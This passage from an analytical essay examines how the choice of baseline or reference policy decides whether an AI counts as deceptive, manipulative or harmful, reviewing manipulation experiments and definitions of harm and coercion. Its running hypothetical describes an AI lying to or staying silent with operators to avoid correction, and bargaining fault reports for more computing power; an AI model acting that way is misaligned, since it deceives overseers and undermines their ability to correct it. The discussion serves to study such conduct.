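If the reference policy is to stay silent, whether the lie counts as deceptive depends on how the operators react to silence. It does if they still audit when they hear nothing, but not if they have stopped auditing because they expect a report. A company that had dismissed its auditors would therefore find it harder to show that its AI was deceptive, which seems backwards.

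Sahbane and colleagues choose an honest reference policy for their main example, a war game in which a weak army defends its position in order to look strong. This is surely the natural choice, but honesty isn't always easy to specify. An AI that thinks there is a 3% chance of a fault could honestly mention the possibility or honestly say the system is probably fine. If the reference policy reports every suspicion and the operators act on each report, an AI that reports only likely faults may count as deceptive.

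They also built a training method, called shielding, around the test. It starts with a reference policy that somebody knows to be safe. During training, a program checks each better-performing policy for deception relative to the current reference, and any policy that passes becomes the new reference. In the number game, where the path-specific objective had failed, shielding found the best honest policy. The reference improves without further human input, but somebody still has to provide the first one. If they chose "always say all clear" by mistake, the check would not flag the lie in the table. Sahbane and colleagues also don't know whether the process reliably leads to good policies. The games are small enough for the program to test every possible situation, which would be difficult with real operators.

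Ward and colleagues propose a test for intention that doesn't need a reference set. Experimenters guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. For example, when a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek help.

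This is the best answer to the complaint that whoever writes the definition chooses the reference, because the alternative behaviour comes from the system itself. However, Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree only for a system that acts optimally under every such change and wouldn't choose its policy over an equally good alternative. The experimenter also has to change the outcome without changing anything else. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

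The company could try something similar by telling its AI that the operators will leave it running whatever it reports. If the AI then admitted the fault, that would suggest it had been lying to stay online, but if it didn't, it might not have believed the operators.

### Who supplies the reference

Apart from this behavioural test, all these proposals take the reference from outside the theory. Someone chooses the random feed, the default action or the policies in the reference set, then calculates the consequences. Nothing in the mathematics rules out a bad choice, so the formula for deception works just as well with "always say all clear" as the reference as it does with honesty.

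Naming the reference policy is still better than leaving it unstated, because others can then dispute it. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that 39% of the 18 papers in their earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games didn't formally define deception at all.

More recent work still leaves the choice to people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that an AI should maximise its estimate of a person's well-being within certain limits. One of these, an influence budget, caps how far the person's preferences may move from where a reference policy would have left them. They say the appropriate reference depends on the person's culture and stage of development, so a tutor for children might need a different one from a news app for adults. Somebody also has to set the size of the budget.

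Kanwal and Tran also separate what an algorithm chooses from how the product presents it. The algorithm may pick the videos, while designers decide that the next one plays automatically. A random feed in the same app would also play automatically, so comparing it with the algorithm's feed measures what the algorithm adds and attributes no influence to the automatic playback. A company that wanted to know how its whole product affects people would need a reference without the product.

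One might try to avoid the choice by requiring an AI to do well under every set of preferences a person might come to have. Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined one such criterion, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under all of those preferences. As Kanwal and Tran point out, inaction always meets this criterion and would probably often be the recommended policy. Inaction is therefore still the reference policy, and the AI has a strong reason to fall back on it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment and found that each either might allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

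Another option is to derive the missing input from the AI's own world model. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers this for a related problem. Its objective measures how well people can achieve a range of possible goals, so somebody has to list the goals. The paper warns that mistakes or manipulation in this list can distort the results, for example if it contains many more variations of some goals than of others. It therefore suggests treating every state in the world model as a possible goal, so no separate list is needed.

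Averaging over everything the AI could have done is one way to apply the same idea to reference policies, but the result would depend on how the model divides up the possibilities. If the operators' AI can phrase a reassurance in a thousand ways and a fault report in only ten, an average that counts each phrasing once is almost entirely reassurance. False reassurance would then have almost no influence when compared with that average.

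## Comparison conditions in experiments on AI manipulation

An experimenter has to decide what the control group will do, whereas a theorist can leave the reference policy unspecified in a formula. That decision sets the baseline, because the experimenter subtracts the control group's results from those of the people who interacted with the AI and treats the difference as the AI's effect.

In a hypothetical experiment, 40% of people choose a harmful purchase after an AI tries to talk them into it, compared with 25% after talking to a neutral AI and 32% after no conversation. The manipulative AI's effect is then 15 percentage points relative to the neutral AI, but only 8 relative to no conversation. Both figures are correct. They differ because the neutral AI talks some people out of the purchase, so 7 of the 15 points come from help that the manipulative AI's users didn't get.

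A company choosing between the two AIs should use the 15-point figure. The 8-point figure is relevant to whether shoppers would be better off without the manipulative AI, provided they would otherwise have talked to nobody.

### What each control isolates

Experimenters usually pick one of five controls:

| What the control group does | What the difference then measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole encounter, including the extra time people spend thinking about the choice |
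| Reads a fixed text on the subject | What a conversation adds to reading, plus any difference in content |
| Chats with an AI about something else | What the AI says about the subject, whether honest or not |
| Talks to a neutral or helpful AI | The AI's aim of steering people, plus the loss of good advice |
| Talks to a human persuader | The advantage of an AI over a person with the same goal |

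A control group that has no conversation comes closest to a world without the AI, but any difference between the groups could then have several causes. People who have discussed a purchase with the AI for ten minutes have also spent ten minutes thinking about it, and may have guessed what the experimenters hope to see. Giving the control group a chat about something else removes some of these differences. Survey researchers call this a placebo, as it serves the same purpose as a sugar pill in a drug trial.

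In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez (2021) reviewed published experiments and found that researchers use placebos inconsistently. A placebo is supposed to adjust for the effects of an experiment's incidental features, but researchers often don't know precisely what those effects are. In that case, Porter and Velez recommend averaging over many placebos instead of relying on one. They had GPT-2, an early language model, write 5,000 placebo texts and used them in two experiments with 2,975 participants.

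Averaging across placebo chats limits the influence of a single odd one, such as a chat about holidays that puts people in a mood to spend. It can't remove an effect that all the placebos share. If every chat is cheerful, for example, the average will still include the effect of cheerfulness. Averaging also doesn't help researchers choose between a placebo and a neutral adviser, because the two controls are used to answer different questions.

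The neutral adviser is the hardest control to interpret. Like the random recommender, it is an active policy that people respond to.

### A neutral AI that moves people

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. Each participant worked through three hypothetical problems, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had four options, one designed to be the best and three to be harmful. Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked with the AI for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

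The neutral version had instructions to give unbiased help and serve the user's interests. The manipulative version had a hidden goal of steering users towards one of the harmful options. A third version had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| Share of decisions that moved | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
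| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The abstract gives slightly different figures for two of the purchase results. These come from the detailed results. Moves to a harmful option include moves from one harmful option to another.)

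After talking to the neutral AI about a purchase, people changed 60% of their decisions, and almost as many changes were for the worse as for the better. Some people would have changed their minds anyway because they rated the same options twice. But no group rated the options twice without an AI, so we can't tell how many of the harmful changes the neutral AI caused. Sabour and colleagues suspect that biases in the model may have caused some of them, and they list the control as a limitation.

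The average ratings help a little, because they show which group moved:

| Change in average rating | Neutral | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases: best option | +1.00 | −0.60 |
| Purchases: harmful option the AI promoted | +0.21 | +1.50 |
| Emotional problems: best option | +1.03 | −0.17 |
| Emotional problems: harmful option the AI promoted | −0.29 | +1.44 |

For emotional problems, the change in users' ratings of the best option was 1.20 points lower with the manipulative AI than with the neutral one. Ratings fell by only 0.17 points among the manipulative AI's users, and the rest of the gap came from the neutral AI's users rating the option higher than before. If people left alone would have kept their original ratings, the manipulative AI did very little to lower people's opinion of the best way of coping, although it did deprive them of good advice.

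The conclusion that the manipulative AI made the harmful option more attractive is much safer, because its own users account for 1.44 points of the 1.73-point difference. A control group without AI could erase the effect on purchases only if its members moved to a harmful option in about 61% of decisions, more than twice the rate with the neutral AI. People seem very unlikely to do this unprompted.

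The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people moved to a harmful option. This conclusion doesn't depend on the control, because it comes from comparing the two manipulative versions. However, each version had only about 40 users for each type of problem, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Adding a group of the same size without AI would have taken about 80 more people.

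### Cards that argue the same case

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI manipulation without a neutral AI for comparison. Their 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read six information cards. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them of one side. For half of these people, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative techniques. For the other half, the model had the same goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

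The cards were one-sided too. The control group therefore also faced an attempt at persuasion, and the comparison measures what a persuasive AI adds to a persuasive text. This matters a great deal when comparing subjects. One measure covers people who were undecided or already leaned towards the promoted side, and counts those who moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement:

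| Subject | AI told to manipulate | Cards | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 58.7% | 57.7% | 1.04 |
| Public policy | 56.2% | 46.8% | 1.46 |
| Finance | 49.1% | 16.8% | 4.76 |

(The percentages follow from counts in the paper.)

The odds ratio divides the odds of moving in the AI group by the odds in the card group, so 1 means no difference. By that measure, the AI was most effective in finance and had almost no effect in health. Yet the share of people who moved after talking to the AI was highest in health and lowest in finance. The order reverses because the cards moved a much larger share of people in health than in finance.

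Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that stronger cards may partly explain the differences between topics. They presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups, which people may have found more appealing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. But weak finance cards can't explain all of finance's lead. Even without comparison to the cards, the AI did better in finance, where it persuaded 65% of people who began on the opposite side, compared with 55% in health.

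In health, the AI without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards, with 50% of people moving further towards the promoted side. This means only that the AI was less persuasive than a set of one-sided reviews. It doesn't show that the AI backfired, because the AI might still have been more persuasive than nothing.

The researchers separately measured how often the AI used manipulative techniques. A language model checked the policy conversations for eight of them, including appeals to fear and guilt. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the AI with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% from the AI without them. These figures would be the same with any control group, because they describe only what the AI wrote, but they do depend on the model doing the checking. That model correctly classified 95% of a set of clear examples labelled by experts, but agreed with human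 raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases.

Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated conversations in which a language model played the participant. These simulations did include an AI instructed only to help the participant decide, and 1.9% of its responses contained a manipulative technique, compared with 64.5% and 22.3% for the two persuading versions.

In the real policy conversations, techniques were more than three times as common with manipulative instructions as without them, but the share of people who moved further towards the promoted side was nearly the same (56.2% against 55.1%). The conversation had an effect of about 9 points compared with the cards, while the instruction to manipulate added about 1 point compared with an AI that only argued its side. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the AI changed people's minds about policy, but gives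 little support to the claim that the manipulative techniques were responsible. The instruction seems to have mattered more in finance and health, but the researchers didn't count techniques in those conversations.

### Human persuaders as the control

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI persuasion with two controls at once. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, participants talked with an AI trying to persuade them, a human trying to do the same, or an AI discussing an unrelated subject. The researchers studied persuasion in general, which need not be manipulative.

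In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could earn bonuses. They moved people 8.3 points further than the unrelated chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

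In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues summarise this as the AI being "more than 3x more effective". The ratio depends on the unrelated chat, but the gap of 14.7 pence doesn't. If A, H and C are the average donations after the AI, the human and the unrelated chat, then

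gap = (A − C) − (H − C) = A − H

ratio = (A − C) / (H − C)

C cancels out of the gap but stays in the ratio. If a different unrelated chat had left people 3 pence more generous, the ratio would have been 18.3 / 3.6, or about 5, and if it had left them 3 pence less generous, 24.3 / 9.6, or about 2.5. Porter and Velez's warning about relying on one placebo therefore applies to the headline ratio, but not to the finding that the AI raised more money than the canvassers.

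A follow-up survey shows how misleading the ratio can be. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The gap between them shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, but the ratio rose from less than 2 to almost 5. This later ratio means very little because the human effect was by then too small to distinguish from zero.

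A human control can also hide an AI's influence. The researchers slowed an AI to the debaters' speed, with replies of about 50 words after a delay of about 90 seconds. It did as well as debaters who had received extra coaching, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Measured against these human experts, the slowed AI appears to have no effect. But the coached debaters moved people 9.7 points further than the unrelated chat did, so the slowed AI must have moved them about as far.

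Whether the AI outperforms people also depends on who those people are and what rules they follow. The human persuaders were strangers to their audience, could only use text, and weren't allowed to paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the humans down, and that friends or doctors writing to people who trust them might do better. A different human control could therefore shrink the AI's lead, but it wouldn't change the finding that the AI persuaded people more than an unrelated chat did.

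Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the relevant control depends on what the AI replaces. A charity that uses the AI instead of canvassers can expect the 14.7 pence. If it would otherwise have contacted nobody, the 21.3 pence is the better guide, assuming that an unrelated chat affects donations about as much as no contact does.

### Is it enough to state the control?

An experimenter could reply that a control doesn't need to be neutral as long as the researchers say what it was, because every effect is measured relative to something. Medical researchers often test a new drug against an older one without assuming that the older drug has no effect.

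Stating the control is enough when the control is what would really happen otherwise. A charity choosing between canvassers and an AI, for example, doesn't need to know whether the canvassers are neutral. Stating the control is also enough when two treatments share it and the reader only wants to know the difference between them.

Describing a control isn't enough when people compare results from different controls. A reader who knows that Akbulut and colleagues used information cards for every topic still wouldn't guess that the cards moved 58% of people in health and 17% in finance. Researchers also have to publish the control group's results, as Akbulut and colleagues did. Even those results don't help if the control that matters is missing. Sabour and colleagues clearly describe their neutral AI and report how its users' decisions changed, but this doesn't show what people would have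 done without any AI.

Stating the control also doesn't show whether it suits the question. Suppose the company tests the AI that falsely reassures its operators, and they correct 5 faults in 100. The false reassurance lowers the correction rate by 15 percentage points compared with a silent AI, 55 compared with no AI report, and 90 compared with an honest report. The company could describe any of these controls in full and report the result accurately, but it would still have to decide which one to use when judging whether the AI manipulated its operators.

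## How the choice of baseline decides the verdict

Suppose the company adopts a simple rule for judging its AI. An influence on the operators counts as manipulative if it moves the probability of a correction by more than 0.25 in either direction. Serious definitions add conditions such as covertness, but a rule this crude makes it easy to see how much depends on the baseline. With the invented figures from the running case, it gives these verdicts:

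| Baseline | Honest report | Refusal | Silence | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI report (0.60) | +0.35, manipulative | −0.20, passes | −0.40, manipulative | −0.55, manipulative |
| Silence (0.20) | +0.75, manipulative | +0.20, passes | 0, passes | −0.15, passes |
| Refusal (0.40) | +0.55, manipulative | 0, passes | −0.20, passes | −0.35, manipulative |
| Honest report (0.95) | 0, passes | −0.55, manipulative | −0.75, manipulative | −0.90, manipulative |

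The operators behave the same way in every row, but the verdict in every column depends on the baseline. When silence is the baseline, the honest report fails the rule and the lie passes. When the honest report is the baseline, only the honest report passes.

If the baseline is silence or refusal, no threshold lets the rule both catch the lie and pass the honest report. The rule can do both only if the baseline is further from the lie (0.05) than from the honest report (0.95), which means above 0.50, and silence and refusal are both below that. If the baseline is the absence of any AI report, any threshold from 0.35 up to just under 0.55 works, although thresholds of 0.40 or more also let silence through.

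The company could instead count only movements away from correction. The honest report would then pass in every row, but so would an AI that frightened operators into correcting faults that don't exist. The company would also be assuming that more correction is better, which is the kind of assumption people adopted baselines to avoid. Any behavior would still pass when compared with silence, including the lie, because a probability of 0.20 can't fall by more than 0.20.

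Any behaviour scores zero when it is the baseline. This would be true even of false reassurance if the company chose it, and the honest report would then score +0.90. Choosing a behaviour as the baseline therefore exempts it from judgement without anyone having to argue that it should be exempt. For example, under a supplier's contract that measures influence "relative to the system's silence", silence counts as having no influence before anyone has examined its effects.

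People who define harm, coercion and unfair selling have faced the same problem, and many of them choose their baseline openly and argue about it.

### Default actions in definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the usual account of harm, on which an action harms people who would have been better off without it, into a formula:

expected harm = E[ max(0, U(default action) − U(actual action)) ]

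U is how good the outcome is for the person. The formula compares what happens to each person with what would have happened to that same person under the default action. Anyone using it to judge whether something was harmful has to supply the default action, along with a causal model of the situation and the person's utility.

In one example, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. Having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob, and not having them is worth 0. If Alice has no obligation to him, the default is that she keeps the clubs, so the harm to Bob is 0. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so the harm is 1, even though her action and Bob's outcome are the same as before.

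When a patient dies untreated, the verdict also depends on the baseline. A doctor who withheld treatment that guidelines required harmed the patient, while a bystander with no duty of care only failed to benefit them. Richens and colleagues add that the bystander's failure may still be morally reprehensible.

The operators' AI seems closer to the shop clerk, because the company installed its reporting channel to hear about faults. A payroll program that happened to notice the same fault would be closer to the bystander. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for picking the default, and they regard the freedom to choose it as a strength of their account. They compare this choice to the one involved in asking whether a treatment is effective, which also requires specifying the alternative.

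Their formula also counts harm that a comparison of probabilities misses when benefits offset it. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive. But half of the people killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.10, while the first treatment's is zero. An AI could similarly raise corrections from 60 faults in 100 to 80 by revealing 30 new ones and distracting the operators from 10 they would have found. Its influence would be +0.20, the same as if it had revealed 20 and distracted them from none.

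Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that on this definition the default action can never do harm. A doctor prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. Prescribing the drug was the obvious default, so it doesn't count as harm under the definition, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient by accident. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case and answer that the default there should be no treatment, because the question is what the drug itself did. This default gives the right answer, but the modeller must already know that the obvious default gives the wrong answer.

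Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility, which is a level of well-being rather than an action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative would have led to a better one. Their example is a customer who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where the default includes a tip because waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them. It doesn't harm the waiter in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

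The companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (2022) also defines the size of the harm as the default utility or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower, minus the utility of what happened. With a customary tip of 20%, the default is 0.2. If the most Alice could give is worth 0.05 and she leaves a dollar, worth 0.01, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The calculation starts from 0.05 rather than 0.2 because the waiter could not have got 0.2 from her.

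We can apply this roughly to the operators by treating the probability of a correction as their utility. Suppose they are entitled to do at least as well as they would with no AI report, so the default is 0.60. Since an honest report was always possible, the harm is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 for silence, 0.20 for refusal and 0.55 for the lie. The honest report does no harm, however much it changes their decision. But an honest report could count as harmful, like the drug, if it were so badly worded that the operators overlooked a fault they would have found themselves. Somebody still has to set the default, and lowering it to 0.20 would reduce the harm of silence to zero.

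The verdict also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away, so the car steers into a fence and injures him. If its only other option was to hit the stationary car, it spared him something worse, and the manufacturer can argue that the injury was justified. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If alerting him counts as an alternative, and assuming Bob is right about his driving, the car did what they call strict harm. The operators' supplier could likewise say that its AI was built only to stay silent or to reassure, and that silence was the better option, but this defence fails once an honest report counts as an alternative.

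A default also has to specify what other people would have done. In another example from *Counterfactual harm*, Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so by a plain comparison Alice did no harm. Similarly, the AI's lie might have no measured influence if a salesman would have told the operators the same thing an hour later. Richens and colleagues deal with the theft by holding Eve's behaviour fixed, so that she doesn't steal in the comparison either. But in a case with the same causal structure, where Alice shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, they let the torturer act in the comparison and conclude that the shot did no harm overall. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller tailor the result, and want a principled way of choosing what to hold fixed.

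Beckers and colleagues don't claim to have a method for choosing the default utility. In one of their cases, a hospital uses an AI that is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses a patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved. The hospital replies that using the AI is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that this policy could have produced. Beckers and colleagues present this as a disagreement about the right default, which their definition makes explicit but doesn't settle.

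### Threats, offers and what people are owed

Philosophers have argued about baselines for coercion since 1969, when Robert Nozick published an article on the subject. Threats, unlike offers, are usually thought to coerce people. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. To tell them apart, we need a baseline to compare the person's situation with. Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

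Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes a statistical baseline, what usually happens, from a moral baseline, what ought to happen. The two usually match, but they differ in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should be beating the slave at all.

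The operators could face a milder version. Suppose the AI says it will report its faults only if the company gives it more computing power. If the operators refuse, the AI stays silent and they correct 20 faults in 100. If such systems have always been silent, that is no worse than usual, and the proposal is an offer. If the AI owed them honest reports all along, they correct 75 fewer faults in 100 by refusing, and the proposal is a threat. It is also a threat compared with the time before they installed the system and cut back on audits, when they corrected 60 in 100.

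The slave case also shows why what usually happens is a poor baseline. The more regularly the owner beats the slave, the more generous it looks to skip a day. In the same way, an industry whose systems had never reported their own faults could make silence normal and then take credit for each honest report. According to *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout, Harry Frankfurt objected that this statistical baseline can also make a mere offer look like a threat. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer.

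When the two baselines disagree, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. Michael Gorr wanted preferences to settle every case, even when the baselines agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that workers would probably like to be paid for nothing, so a warning that the company will fire them for shirking would count as coercion. Preferences are an awkward standard for the AI as well, because operators who would rather not hear about faults late on a Friday would make silence the baseline.

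Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) relies mainly on the moral baseline. He counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and as coercive only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), another handout from the same course, illustrates the first condition with someone who will rescue a drowning man only if paid $10,000. This is an offer if we expect the man to drown otherwise, but a threat if the rescuer had a duty to save him anyway. Psychiatrists have adopted the moral baseline too. *Coercion, Power Relations, and the Expectations Patients Bring to Mental Health Treatment* (Khalid and Brendel, 2024) describes an account on which a clinician coerces a patient by telling them they will lose a freedom they have a right to if they refuse care.

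A moral baseline matches most people's judgement of the slave owner, but it fits less well when a police officer says "drop the gun or I'll shoot". The officer seems to coerce the gunman, even though the threat is legitimate. Kiener also reports the complaint that moral-baseline accounts are circular. If we have to know that a proposal is wrongful before we can call it coercive, calling it coercive doesn't explain why it is wrongful.

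The same complaint applies to making honest reporting the baseline for manipulation. If the company calls the AI's silence manipulative because the AI owed the operators a report, it can't also say that the AI owed them a report because silence is manipulative. It needs another reason, such as that the operators gave up their audits on the understanding that the AI would tell them about faults. That is a good reason, but it already explains most of what is wrong with the silence, without any appeal to manipulation.

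According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allowed several baselines and chose among them depending on what was at issue. On his analysis, though, questions of wrongdoing and responsibility seem to require a moral baseline.

### What the law compares with

European law contains a counterfactual test for AI manipulation. *Chapter II* of the EU AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by clearly weakening their capacity for informed choice. It must also lead them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely.

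An honest report passes this test under any baseline, because it isn't a deceptive technique and doesn't impair anyone's ability to decide. Applying the law therefore doesn't lead to the worst verdicts in the table. But showing that the technique caused the decision still requires a baseline, and the article doesn't specify what the AI would "otherwise" have been doing.

That gap could decide a case. Suppose the AI falsely reassures the operators, they leave a fault uncorrected, and the fault injures someone. Out of 100 faults, they leave 95 uncorrected after a false reassurance. If we assume that they would have corrected the other 5 in any case, these are the numbers that turn on the baseline:

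| What the AI would otherwise have done | Of the 95 uncorrected faults, how many the operators would have corrected |
|---|---|
| Stayed silent | 15 (16%) |
| Made no report, because no reporting system existed | 55 (58%) |
| Reported honestly | 90 (95%) |

A court deciding whether the lie more likely than not changed the decision would find that it did in the last two rows but not in the first. The supplier would have a strong incentive to argue that its system would otherwise have said nothing.

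The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this ban and the others in the Act. The Commission notes that the guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate.

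It is less clear whether silence could count as a deceptive technique. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which commented on a draft from June 2023, proposed a definition of deception that would include giving incomplete information about a system's limitations and misrepresenting what the system knows. The definition would apply only to intentional acts that aim to distort a user's understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. One of the paper's examples is a system that withholds information when prompted for it. The definition might therefore cover an AI that ignored a direct question about its faults, but it is harder to say whether it would cover one that nobody had asked.

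The same paper proposes that a decision is informed only if the person understands the matter, has accurate information, is free from manipulation and understands how the AI is influencing them. Applied to the Act, this definition is also circular, because the Act identifies banned manipulation partly by its effect on informed decisions.

EU consumer law deals more directly with silence. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader can mislead people by omitting material information, which is information an average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The omission must also be likely to lead that consumer to a purchase or other transaction they would not have chosen otherwise. "Otherwise" fairly clearly means "if they had had the information", so the baseline for judging the trader's silence is disclosure.

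Sunstein's *Manipulation* describes a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out compulsory fees of another $90. A guest who sees the advertisement knows more than if there had been none, having learned about the hotel and most of its price, but underestimates the price by $90 a night, which a complete advertisement would have prevented.

Consumer law can use disclosure as a baseline because legislators have partly decided what sellers owe buyers. For offers to buy, the directive lists information that counts as material, including the price with taxes. It wouldn't protect the operators, because they are running a business. It also doesn't list what an AI system must reveal about its own condition, so someone would have to write that list.

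### Is silence only an omission?

A defender of silence can accept all the numbers and still object to counting a failure to act as an action. For any decision, countless people and machines could have said something useful and didn't. If all of them influenced the decision, the word "influence" would be useless. An AI that lies gives the operators a false belief, whereas one that stays silent leaves them with their logs, and it is their own decision to take silence for good news or let their auditors go. Most people draw a similar distinction when they judge it worse to throw someone overboard than to fail to pull them out of the water.

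There is also a practical argument for using silence as the baseline for AI in particular. An AI held responsible for everything it left unsaid would have a reason to interrupt whenever its words might change a decision. A powerful AI that did this freely would be more worrying than one that kept quiet, and nobody could list in advance everything it ought to mention. On this view, silence is the right baseline because it is the only thing an AI can always do without imposing on anyone.

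Much of this is right about blame. People who fail to help often deserve less blame than people who do damage, and an AI with no duty to report may deserve none. But the baseline is meant to measure an effect, and excusing the AI doesn't change what the operators do. Beckers and colleagues mention someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. Under the standard definition of causation they use, not acting can be a cause. The plants would die just the same if nobody had promised anything, but because of the promise, the neighbour knows whom to blame.

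The point about countless silent bystanders is also about blame. We measure the effect of one AI's silence by comparing it with one named alternative, such as an honest report from the same AI. The result doesn't make every other silent machine responsible. The effect still counts even though it passes through the operators' own reasoning, because the lie also works through their reasoning, since they have to believe it.

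Some omissions have no effect. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank and does nothing. An enemy marksman shoots the soldier, but a second marksman would have shot him if the officer had attempted a rescue. The soldier dies either way, so they conclude that the officer's inaction did him no harm. The AI's silence would be equally harmless if its operators ignored every report it made. We can find that out only by comparing their decisions with and without a report.

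Many real cases also mix speech with silence. Sunstein describes someone who sells a house to a naive buyer by stressing that it has needed no repairs for ten years, when it will clearly need plenty within six months. Sunstein calls this deception even though every statement is true. An AI that accurately reports on nine components and leaves out the faulty tenth would do much the same. Calling the silence a mere omission is a weak defence here, because the true statements make the missing one harder to notice.

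Sunstein also prefers to define manipulation before deciding whether it was wrong, since a doctor might manipulate a patient for the sake of the patient's health. The company could treat silence the same way, first measuring how its AI's silence affects the operators, then deciding whether the AI had a duty to speak and whether fewer interruptions justify that effect. It may well excuse the silence, but 80 of every 100 faults would still go uncorrected, which is a reason to bring back the auditors.

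## Substitutes for a neutral baseline

An absent AI, a silent one and one that refuses all affect the operators' decision, so it makes sense to look for a standard that doesn't depend on what the AI would otherwise have done. People have proposed several, and most work better than silence in the case of the faulty system, but each still requires someone to make a value judgement.

### What an informed person would decide

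The simplest candidate is the decision a person would make if they knew the relevant facts. Operators who know about the fault correct it 95% of the time, so measuring against this baseline gives the same result for every influence as measuring against an honest report.

The two standards give different results if the AI doesn't know about its fault and tells the operators in good faith that it has found nothing wrong. An honest AI in the same position would say the same thing, so by that standard the AI has had no influence. But it has done as much damage as the lie when compared with informed operators, because the operators hear the same words. The informed standard therefore measures how badly the operators were served, and a definition of manipulation would have to add a condition about what the AI knew.

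It's harder to say which facts are relevant. Suppose operators make the correction only 70% of the time if they also learn that it takes a day's work, but 90% of the time if they then hear that the same fault injured someone at another company. Both facts are true and arguably relevant. The original honest report has an influence of zero if the baseline includes neither fact, +0.25 if it includes only the first, and +0.05 if it includes both.

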